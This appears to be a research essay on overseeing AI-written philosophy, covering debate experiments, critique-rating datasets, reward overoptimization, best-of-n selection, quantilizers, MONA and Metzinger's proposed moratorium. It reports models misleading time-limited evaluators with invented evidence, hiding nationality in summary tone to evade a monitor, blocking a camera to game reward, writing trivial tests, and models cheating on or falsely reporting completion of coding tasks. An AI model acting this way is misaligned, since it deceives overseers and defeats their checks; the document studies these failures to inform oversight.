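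AI judges had mixed results. Without any prompting about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges were all weaker than the debaters, as human judges of a much more capable AI would be.

Two other experiments changed the rules of debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge could verify, and reports that judges' accuracy rose by 12.9% on average. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged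 whether the solution was correct. In three of five combinations of models, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with the critic. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just reporting them. They caution that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. A single critique was also about as useful as a longer exchange, so one refutation check may provide most of the benefit of debate, at least when the models have finished training. In philosophy, judges may often be unable to test objections, because they can't check whether a premise is false by running it, as a programmer can with an input that a critic says will break a program.

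Earlier results agree with this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies in which judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing an adviser to defend answers it would not choose makes debate look better by comparison. They also note that debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, and less when the judge could read it too.

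Irving and colleagues' experiment also worked by revealing hidden evidence. The debaters showed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a judging program that saw nothing else, and they could not lie about the pixels. With six pixels, the program identified 88.9% of the digits when the debaters chose the pixels and 59.4% when they did not. A philosophical debate rarely reveals facts of this kind, although a critic who thinks of a new counterexample comes close to doing so.

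Nearly all of these experiments used models not trained to debate, although the original proposal was about training. Carro and colleagues mention one recent study in which such training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Can AI judge a critique?

Checking philosophy by refutation requires someone who can tell a good objection from a bad one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people and language models can do this when nobody knows the right answer to the underlying question. The researchers collected 951 critiques of arguments about topics such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Up to six people rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central its target is to the argument,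 how strongly it refutes that target, how clear it is and how good it is overall. The clarity scale is partly a defence against obfuscated arguments.

One argument in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It says that Bertie's Aunt Dahlia believes he morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of her beliefs are true, and that he therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". This objection is wrong because reporting someone's moral belief is not making a moral claim. The three raters each gave the critique an overall score of 0 or 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique locates the moral claim in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the raters scored it between 0.95 and 1.

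GPT-5 did best of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on a weighted scale where 0 is perfect agreement, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were approaching expert performance. They also warned that a model could score well by noticing style, because the long critiques they had written themselves were almost always strong. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) has since tested newer models on a version of the dataset, but it used a different prompt, so its scores can't show how much those models improve on GPT-5.

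More capable models were generally better at rating the critiques, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, that is a problem for Shulman's plan to choose AI philosophers by their success on checkable questions.

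The human raters agreed more than one might expect, given how much philosophers disagree. In a test, they rated 52 critiques separately and then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. They resolved nearly all of their large disagreements. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, which supports the idea that people can judge an objection without settling the underlying question. But the raters were a small group, most of whom had built the dataset together, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have agreed less.

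Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters read the text differently, and in another, they disagreed about whether the argument already accounted for the objection. The third was about an intuition. According to the argument, poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique described two people without legs, one born that way and one whose legs the government removed at birth, and suggested it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. One rater gave this critique 0.35 overall, and the other three gave it between 0.70 and 0.78.

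## What training for approval does to arguments

A judge who rates arguments fairly well may do worse once developers use those ratings to train the system that writes the arguments. Training removes the faults the judge notices and leaves the ones the judge misses, so the judge catches a smaller share of the flawed arguments that remain.

### How selection hides faults

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 arguments, of which 300 are sound, 400 have an obvious fault and 300 have a hidden one, such as a false premise that nearly everybody finds plausible. The judge approves 80% of the sound arguments, 10% of those with obvious faults and 95% of those with hidden ones. Arguments with hidden faults could easily win approval more often than sound ones, because an author who doesn't have to be right can choose the premises readers like best and leave out awkward qualifications. After each round,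 developers train the system to produce the same mix of arguments as the judge approved.

| Rounds of training | Arguments the judge approves | Arguments that are sound | Flawed arguments the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 30% | 54% |
| 1 | 83% | 42% | 15% |
| 2 | 88% | 41% | 6% |
| 5 | 91% | 30% | 5% |
| 10 | 93% | 15% | 5% |

The first round improves the arguments by removing most of the obvious faults. After that, approval keeps rising while soundness falls, and by the fifth round the arguments are no better than at the start. The judge is as careful as before but now rejects only one flawed argument in 20.

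The decline depends on the judge approving arguments with hidden faults more often than sound ones. If the judge approved both equally often, the share of sound arguments would level off at 50%. Even then, no one could use the judge's approval to tell which arguments were sound.

All of this can happen without a system that is trying to deceive anyone, and even without training, since a person who generates many answers and keeps the highest-rated one applies the same pressure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) models both training and this kind of selection for one fault, agreeing with a false belief that the user's question reveals. For example, someone who asks an AI system why shrimp cannot suffer reveals which answer they expect.

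### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

The usual way to train for approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to get high scores from the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes models more convincing without making them more correct, using small language models and two tasks with known answers.

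The reading task used passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each with a question and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The team hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

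Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two experiments, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's evaluations of arguments about such passages, and the other from the general preferences of users on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

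| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

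Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points for the reading model trained on general preferences. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers themselves became more convincing.

Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed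 58.3% of the official tests but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### The failed replication

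In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem in the reading experiment's code. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the passages so short that the model being trained lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. When the researchers reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

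Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training against the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The critics repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human evaluators. They found that the programming experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They don't dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that withholding the passage imitated real evaluators, who lack the time to check long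 texts. One reader objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice.

The critics have the better case about ordinary training, at least for the reading task, because a developer who wants correct answers would let the reward model see the passage. But philosophy may resemble the faulty experiment more than the repaired one, because someone judging an argument about shrimp has no passage that says whether shrimp suffer. Together, the experiments suggest that training for approval makes answers more accurate when the judge has the facts that settle the question, and mainly makes them more persuasive when the judge doesn't.

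*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%, but also made four kinds of misleading language more common on a set of marketplace questions: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of a language model's output changes as the model is trained to raise a score. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the judge and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the judge, using up to 90,000 comparisons, then optimized a language model against one of these imitators and recorded both scores. The imitator's score kept rising, while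 the judge's score rose and then fell.

When they optimized by generating many responses and keeping the best, the judge's score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the selected responses have moved from what the original model would write. The constant α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement disappears. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to selections from up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slower decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward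 model.

Quality falls like this when high ratings increasingly come from something other than quality, such as the hidden faults in the earlier table. Random mistakes alone would not normally cause it. Suppose a rating equals true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. An argument rated two points higher is then one point better on average, so selecting for high ratings is inefficient but still improves quality.

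More comparisons make the imitator harder to exploit, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. In an idealized version of their theory, doubling the improvement available from 1,000 would take about a trillion comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both formulas imply sharply diminishing returns.

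Both studies measure the gap between a judge and a model that imitates the judge. More data can narrow that gap, but it doesn't correct the judge's own errors. A reward model that imitated a philosopher perfectly would reproduce all of that philosopher's blind spots.

### Persuading champion debaters' audiences

Even AI systems with no special training in persuasion can sway human judges. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading language models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

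The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages as short as the debaters' and at the same speed.

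This suggests that the number of claims is the main cause. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell how many of the claims were false, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

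Good evidence persuades people, so an argument can be both persuasive and correct. But being persuaded is evidence for a conclusion only if the persuader succeeds more often when the conclusion is true. Suppose an AI system convinces 60% of readers when its conclusion is true and 50% when it is false. A reader who began with even odds and ends up convinced should think the conclusion is only about 55% likely to be true.

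The study is weaker evidence about careful philosophical review. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, the topics were political, and the participants were not experts. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. A philosopher with a week to read one argument could check its claims, but that wouldn't help much if the flaw was in a premise the philosopher already believed.

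### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

Bowkis and colleagues expect the same selection in AI systems that do safety research. Training on human feedback makes the research look correct to the judges, so the remaining errors resemble the ones people miss. Further training could make those errors harder to spot.

Human researchers also write for referees and funders. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but argue that AI research is under more pressure to win approval. They conclude that AI research that passes review might contain more errors than human research that does. Reviewers may also have to hurry through much more of it. If AI systems begin to design the measures people use to judge safety research, a hidden flaw in one measure would affect all the work that relies on it.

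This is a prediction, and current errors are often easier to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. A reviewer can catch both by running the code. The argument also assumes the final reviewers miss the same faults as the people whose ratings shaped training. Reviewers who tend to miss different faults would still catch some errors.

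### Why philosophy is more exposed than programming

A faulty program can fool its reviewer and still fail later. If a payroll program passes every test but miscalculates overtime, some employees will get the wrong pay and complain. The developers can fix the program, add a test for overtime and use the failure in the next round of training. Wen and colleagues could measure how often programs misled people because official tests, averaging 34 per problem, exposed faults the evaluators had missed.

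A false philosophical premise may never cause an observable failure. Suppose a government accepts an AI system's argument that shrimp cannot suffer, and the argument is wrong. Shrimp farms will operate exactly as they would if it were right. Nobody will have a reason to complain, and developers will have no example of the fault to train on, so the next system can win approval with the same argument.

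Bowkis and colleagues have a related worry about safety research, where testing a conclusion may mean deploying a dangerous system, which could be catastrophic. Many ethical questions have no test at all, even a dangerous one.

Persuasion can also change the intuitions about cases that philosophers often use to test theories. If AI systems convinced most people that shrimp don't matter, later judges would find that premise more obvious and approve it more readily. By contrast, a faulty program's official tests stay the same however many people the program fools.

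### Whether training can improve arguments and judges

Training for approval can still make arguments better. Judges notice many faults, and removing them improves the argument, as in the first round of the invented example and the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. Chandna and colleagues' increase from 49% to 72% is the best evidence here that optimizing for general human preferences can produce more correct answers. But it comes from questions whose answers are in a text, and nobody can measure a similar increase in philosophy.

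The evidence on clarity is mixed. Wen and colleagues' reading model learned to stop contradicting itself, which is a virtue in any argument and makes a sound one easier to assess. But the model-written programs in their study became less readable, because the reward depended on passing tests and not on clarity. Philosophers who rate arguments could reward clear premises and explicit steps. This would help readers find a disputed premise, though a clear premise can still be false.

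Judges can learn as well. In the invented example, suppose the judge learns to recognize a third of the hidden faults and approves arguments with the remaining hidden faults as often as sound ones. After training, the share of sound arguments would level off at 60% instead of 50%. Bowkis and colleagues list ways to improve human judgment, including better selection and training of judges and more structured discussion, but doubt that these will be enough.

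Judges also need to find out when they were wrong. A code reviewer finds out whenever a program they approved fails. To train philosophical judges in the same way, a teacher would need arguments that experts once accepted and later agreed were mistaken. The account of knowledge that Gettier refuted is one example, but philosophy has few others that all its experts would agree on.

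## Ways to limit optimization for approval

Reviewers can't reject a fault they don't see, but developers can choose how strongly to select for the reviewers' approval. To compare the main ways of doing this, suppose an AI system writes essays on whether shrimp can suffer. In 1% of its drafts there is a fault that reviewers don't notice but that makes them rate those drafts above all the others. A draft chosen at random has a 1% chance of containing the fault.

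### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

The simplest way to optimize for approval is to generate several drafts and keep the one with the highest rating, which researchers call best-of-n selection. With 100 drafts, a faulty one wins whenever at least one of them has the fault, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Even if evaluators' only mistake is to overrate about one draft in a hundred, selecting the draft they rate highest is likely to pick an overrated one when there are many drafts. The chance that at least one draft is overrated is just under 10% with 10 drafts and above 99.99% with 1,000.

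Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far selection moves a model's output, and for best-of-n selection there is a simple formula for it. Imagine all possible drafts in order of rating, with u as a draft's position on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the best of n makes a draft at position u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected drafts, which works out as

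ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For 100 drafts, the formula gives about 3.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives two answers equally often. Selecting the better answer moves that model by at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however many samples it produces. For essays the bound is nearly exact, because a model hardly ever writes the same essay twice.

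Developers often limit KL divergence during training to keep a model close to its original behaviour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that this distance has no direct connection to how dangerous a change is or how hard it is to supervise, and that the right limit is hard to judge when the overseer can't see the fault. In the shrimp essays, for example, choosing the best of 26 drafts moves the output by at most 2.3 nats and selects one with the fault 23% of the time. A system that learned to produce the fault deliberately could include it in 64% of its essays and move the same distance. Guaranteeing a rate of 10% or less would require a limit of about 0.14 nats, which is too strict even for choosing the better of two drafts.

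A little optimization isn't always safe either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of optimizing a system with only five possible outputs for each of two flawed ratings. True quality rises and then falls under one rating, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but falls from the start under the other.

Generating fewer drafts is still an easy precaution. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n drafts beats a single draft in at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons. That limit is 91% for 10 drafts and 99% for 100, so going from 10 to 100 adds about eight percentage points to the win rate and more than 50 to the chance of the fault.

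*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes keeping the many drafts but lowering the rating of any response that looks unfamiliar. Its reasoning is that a reward model rates typical responses fairly accurately, but selecting from many drafts tends to find atypical ones. The lower rating could catch an essay with a bizarre structure or strange invented evidence. It would be less likely to catch a false premise that most people accept, because essays containing that premise look normal.

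### Quantilizers

Another option is to stop choosing the best draft. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the available actions and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If it picks from the top tenth of the shrimp essays, it has a 10% chance of selecting a faulty one, because all the faulty drafts are in that tenth and make up a tenth of it.

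The method comes with a guarantee that doesn't require anyone to know what the fault is. Picking at random from the top fraction q either rules a draft out or makes it 1/q times as likely. Provided that no draft does less than zero harm,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × the expected harm of a draft taken at random.

Sampling from the top tenth limits expected harm to at most 10 times the baseline, and sampling from the top hundredth limits it to at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other method does better while offering the same protection.

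Limiting optimization for approval lowers quality whenever the evaluators are right. To estimate by how much, suppose quality is normally distributed among drafts without the fault, evaluators rank those drafts correctly, and a faulty draft is worth no more than an average one. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average draft.

| How someone picks the draft | Chance of the fault | Average quality | Average quality if no draft had the fault |
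|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 10 | 10% | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| At random from the top tenth | 10% | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Best of 100 | 63% | 0.92 | 2.51 |
| At random from the top hundredth | 100% | 0 | 2.67 |

Choosing from the top tenth would give essays about three-quarters of a standard deviation worse than choosing the best of 100 if the evaluators had no blind spot, but it gives essays better by nearly as much when they have one. Choosing the best of 10 carries almost the same risk as choosing from the top tenth and gives worse essays, as one would expect from Taylor's result.

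A wrong choice of q can leave only faulty drafts, as in the last row, where they make up the entire top hundredth. To avoid this, developers would need some idea of how common the fault is before choosing q, but a hidden fault is hard to count. Farquhar and colleagues also say that both the fraction and the distribution to sample from are difficult to choose.

The guarantee is relative to the chosen distribution. Taylor suggests weighting actions by how likely a person would be to take them. A system already trained for approval is a much worse starting point. If 30% of its drafts have a fault that reviewers find irresistible, the top tenth will contain only drafts with that fault, and the bound gives no protection because 10 times 30% is more than 100%.

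Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A philosophical argument with several stages raises a similar problem. If a system picks each of three stages from the top tenth of candidates, it can make a particular combination 1,000 times as likely. A misleading combination that would normally occur in one of every 1,000 essays could then occur in all of them.

The method is easy to apply to finished drafts, since it only takes a ranking and a random number. Building it into training is harder, and a participant in an online discussion at Forethought called that an open problem. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith gives a more general reason to avoid maximizing. A system that tries to be honest, without trying to maximize honesty, is less likely to end up in strange cases where its concept of honesty differs from ours. But he warns that rules that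 block one bad option can still push a system to the nearest bad option that isn't blocked.

### Rewarding each step by itself

A system working on a long project can also win approval through a series of steps that each look harmless. It might persuade its readers to accept an odd definition of suffering in one essay and rely on that definition in the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it rewards a step for the approval that later steps receive.

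Farquhar and colleagues propose a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, to remove that incentive. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the step with the highest value of

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps.

Under MONA, it learns to choose the step with the highest value of

reward for this step + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be.

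The training is short-sighted, but the system can still learn to make long-term plans because the overseer considers future effects when estimating a step's value. The system has no incentive to learn plans whose usefulness the overseer can't see. The overseer may consult other people or commission research, but must not base the estimate on what happened after the step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings where a system could earn more reward through a multi-step trick. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them, but not for thorough tests. The version with ordinary training learned to write ten copies of one trivial test. When asked for a program to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list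 unchanged. The version trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told both versions to act like bad programmers so that training had room to improve them, which makes the setting less realistic.

In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from its own summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With one point for each correct decision and minus one for each mistake, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training produced a higher score, although a monitoring program found almost no references to nationality. The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone instead.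 One described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the new summary said the same income left very little to spare. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The third setting was a small grid where a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in, so a program that first blocked the camera could score twice. Using the original team's data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never did.

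These results depend on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a separate model that had finished training, and based the approval on the outcome of that model's decision. The system went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. The equivalent mistake in a philosophical project would be to reward a definition because the finished essay later persuaded people.

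Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with one that had to learn from examples. The best run never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, since the run had 1,536 steps and the original had about a million. A program that usually fails at the task hasn't had much chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

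For the shrimp essays, MONA's value depends on whether the fault takes one step or two. Suppose it needs an odd definition, which appears in 10% of first steps, and a conclusion that exploits the definition, which appears in 10% of second steps. Before training, both appear together in 1% of essays. Evaluators are indifferent to the definition by itself but love the finished argument. Ordinary training would eventually put both parts in nearly every essay. MONA would leave the definition at around 10%, because the definition earns no reward by itself, but the system would learn to exploit it whenever it appeared, so the fault would occur in about 10% of essays. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system may produce the first half of a trick by chance.

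MONA does nothing to stop a fault that fits entirely within one flattering argument. The evaluators approve the argument, and training reinforces it just as ordinary training would. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear. They think one-step tricks are usually easier to detect, and advise developers to make each step small enough for people to judge accurately. That is good advice for computer code, but a false premise can fit in one short sentence, and breaking an argument into sentences doesn't help a reader who believes the premise.

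### Withholding rewards, grading skill and reserving judges

Developers could choose not to reward a system for its philosophical conclusions. They would train it on other subjects, ask it philosophical questions afterwards, and use evaluators only to reject poor answers. For the shrimp essays, the fault would still appear in 1% of drafts. If evaluators rejected the half they rated lower and someone picked at random from the rest, the chance of choosing a faulty draft would rise only to 2%.

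The drawback is that all the model's skill in philosophy would have to come from its general training. The measure is also hard to enforce, because a model that learns to please users when they ask about history or cooking may do the same when they ask about ethics. Even a model with no approval training has learned from text by people, who tend to write what they and their readers find plausible.

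A less drastic measure is to reward philosophical skill but not agreement with the evaluator. Bentham's Bulldog recommends this, except that a sufficiently absurd conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, counts as evidence of bad reasoning. Having the system argue for both sides and rewarding it for the average grade would discourage flattery. But evaluators who find a false premise obvious will probably regard an author who uses it as skilful. Suppose half of the faulty essays win by flattering the evaluators' opinions and half by using a false premise that looks like good reasoning. If grading for skill entirely removed the advantage of flattery, the highest-graded of 100 drafts would still contain the false premise 39% of the time.

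Developers can also keep some judges out of training and have them assess the finished system. Suppose a reserved judge assesses essays that were each the best of 100 drafts, so that 63% of them have the fault. If the judge rejects 90% of the faulty essays and 20% of the others, only 18% of the approved essays are faulty. But if the fault persuades the reserved judge as it did the other judges, so that the judge approves every faulty essay and still rejects 20% of the others, the faulty share rises to 68%. Reserving judges from a different philosophical tradition is therefore more useful than reserving a random tenth of the existing panel.

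Reserved judges lose their value if developers keep retraining a system until the judges approve it. Even if a faulty system has only a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. Developers can keep the judges useful for longer by using them rarely, replacing them often, and telling the training team only whether a system passed.

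### The ladder of evaluators

All of these measures leave the evaluators' blind spots in place. Bentham's Bulldog has a plan for replacing the evaluators with better ones, called the escalating ladder:

1. Philosophers design tests of philosophical skill and grade AI systems on them.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the systems until they are somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. The improved systems grade the next generation.
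4. Each new generation grades the one after it.

The plan requires each level to judge philosophy that is slightly better than it can produce. Readers can admire Parfit without being able to match him, but they usually read him after other philosophers have praised him for decades, so their admiration may be partly due to his reputation. A fairer test would give students unsigned papers by authors of different ability and check whether the students rank the papers as experts do.

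Experts in other fields sometimes fail to recognise work better than their own. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood after the game that it was brilliant. An evaluator grading that move would have marked it down. In Go, at least, evaluators can eventually correct such mistakes by seeing who wins.

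Bentham's Bulldog allows that recognising good philosophy may at some level stop being easier than doing it, but thinks it would be a bit surprising if this happened abruptly. A gradual change would be more dangerous, because the grades would look normal while becoming less reliable.

Errors could also accumulate across levels. Suppose that at each level 1% of the candidate systems have a blind spot that makes their graders rank them above the rest, and that later levels inherit it. If developers choose the best of 100 candidates each time, the chance of avoiding a blind spot through five levels is 0.37⁵, or less than 1%. If they pick at random from the top tenth, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%, though each level then improves less on the one before. These figures would be too pessimistic if systems that are better at philosophy could see the faults of the systems that graded them, as people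 sometimes notice their teachers' mistaken assumptions.

Researchers could test the lower levels of a ladder now by having weak, medium and strong models each grade essays by a model stronger than itself, then comparing the grades with those of expert philosophers. If accuracy fell as the gap in ability widened, developers would know to keep the levels close together. But expert grades can be used to check the models' grades only up to the experts' own level, and the plan depends on the graders being accurate above it.

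For those higher levels, Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AI systems as graders and trusting the conclusions on which their successors converge. Today's models already converge a good deal, possibly for the wrong reasons. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University, gave AI models questions from a 2020 survey of professional philosophers and found that most of the models often agreed even where the philosophers were divided. Separate ladders that began with such models might reach the same conclusions because of views their first models already shared.

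Convergence would mean even less if part of ethics depends on human psychology, which Carlsmith considers plausible. Teaching an AI system to do ethics would then partly mean teaching it to reason as humans do. Each generation of graders might approve small departures from human reasoning, and after many generations the systems could agree on conclusions that people would reject even after careful reflection. Philosophers could check for this drift by continuing to grade a sample of each generation's work themselves, for as long as they could follow it.

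## Deferring decisions that depend on philosophy: the proposed moratorium on artificial suffering and the long reflection

A government that can't tell whether an AI system's moral argument is sound may be able to put off the decision that depends on it. Two proposals would do this on a very large scale. Thomas Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that might create conscious machines, because such machines might suffer. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want humanity to make itself safe first and settle its deepest questions of value later.

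### Metzinger's argument

A conscious system is one that has experiences. Metzinger argues for the ban roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines might suffer in enormous numbers, and nobody might be able to undo the damage.
3. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to machines, so nobody can calculate this risk.
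4. It is wrong to run a risk of this size that nobody can calculate.

He thinks that conscious machines could eventually far outnumber people, and that at most a few million policymakers and researchers would be directly responsible for their existence.

Metzinger pairs the ban with a duty to fund research on artificial suffering. Depending on what researchers learn, governments could lift the ban before 2050 or extend it. He makes a start on this research by proposing four conditions that any system must meet in order to suffer:

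- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences the suffering as its own.
- It has negative states, which it wants to end.
- It experiences those states as simply real and can't distance itself from them.

If Metzinger is right, an engineer could show that a machine can't suffer by showing that it has no model of itself, even if nobody knows whether it is conscious. Showing that a machine meets all four conditions wouldn't prove that it suffers, because he doesn't claim that they are enough. The conditions are also a philosophical theory that nobody can yet test on machines. If pain can exist without a sense of self, for example, engineers who relied on the self-model condition would wrongly conclude that some machines can't suffer.

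*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) traces the proposal in the 2021 paper to a 2015 policy paper that Metzinger co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Foundation. He presented his case at the European Parliament in 2017 and served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020. He says the group removed artificial suffering from its final documents after a short discussion, mainly because industry lobbyists thought that talk of long-term risks would harm their marketing.

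### What the ban would cover

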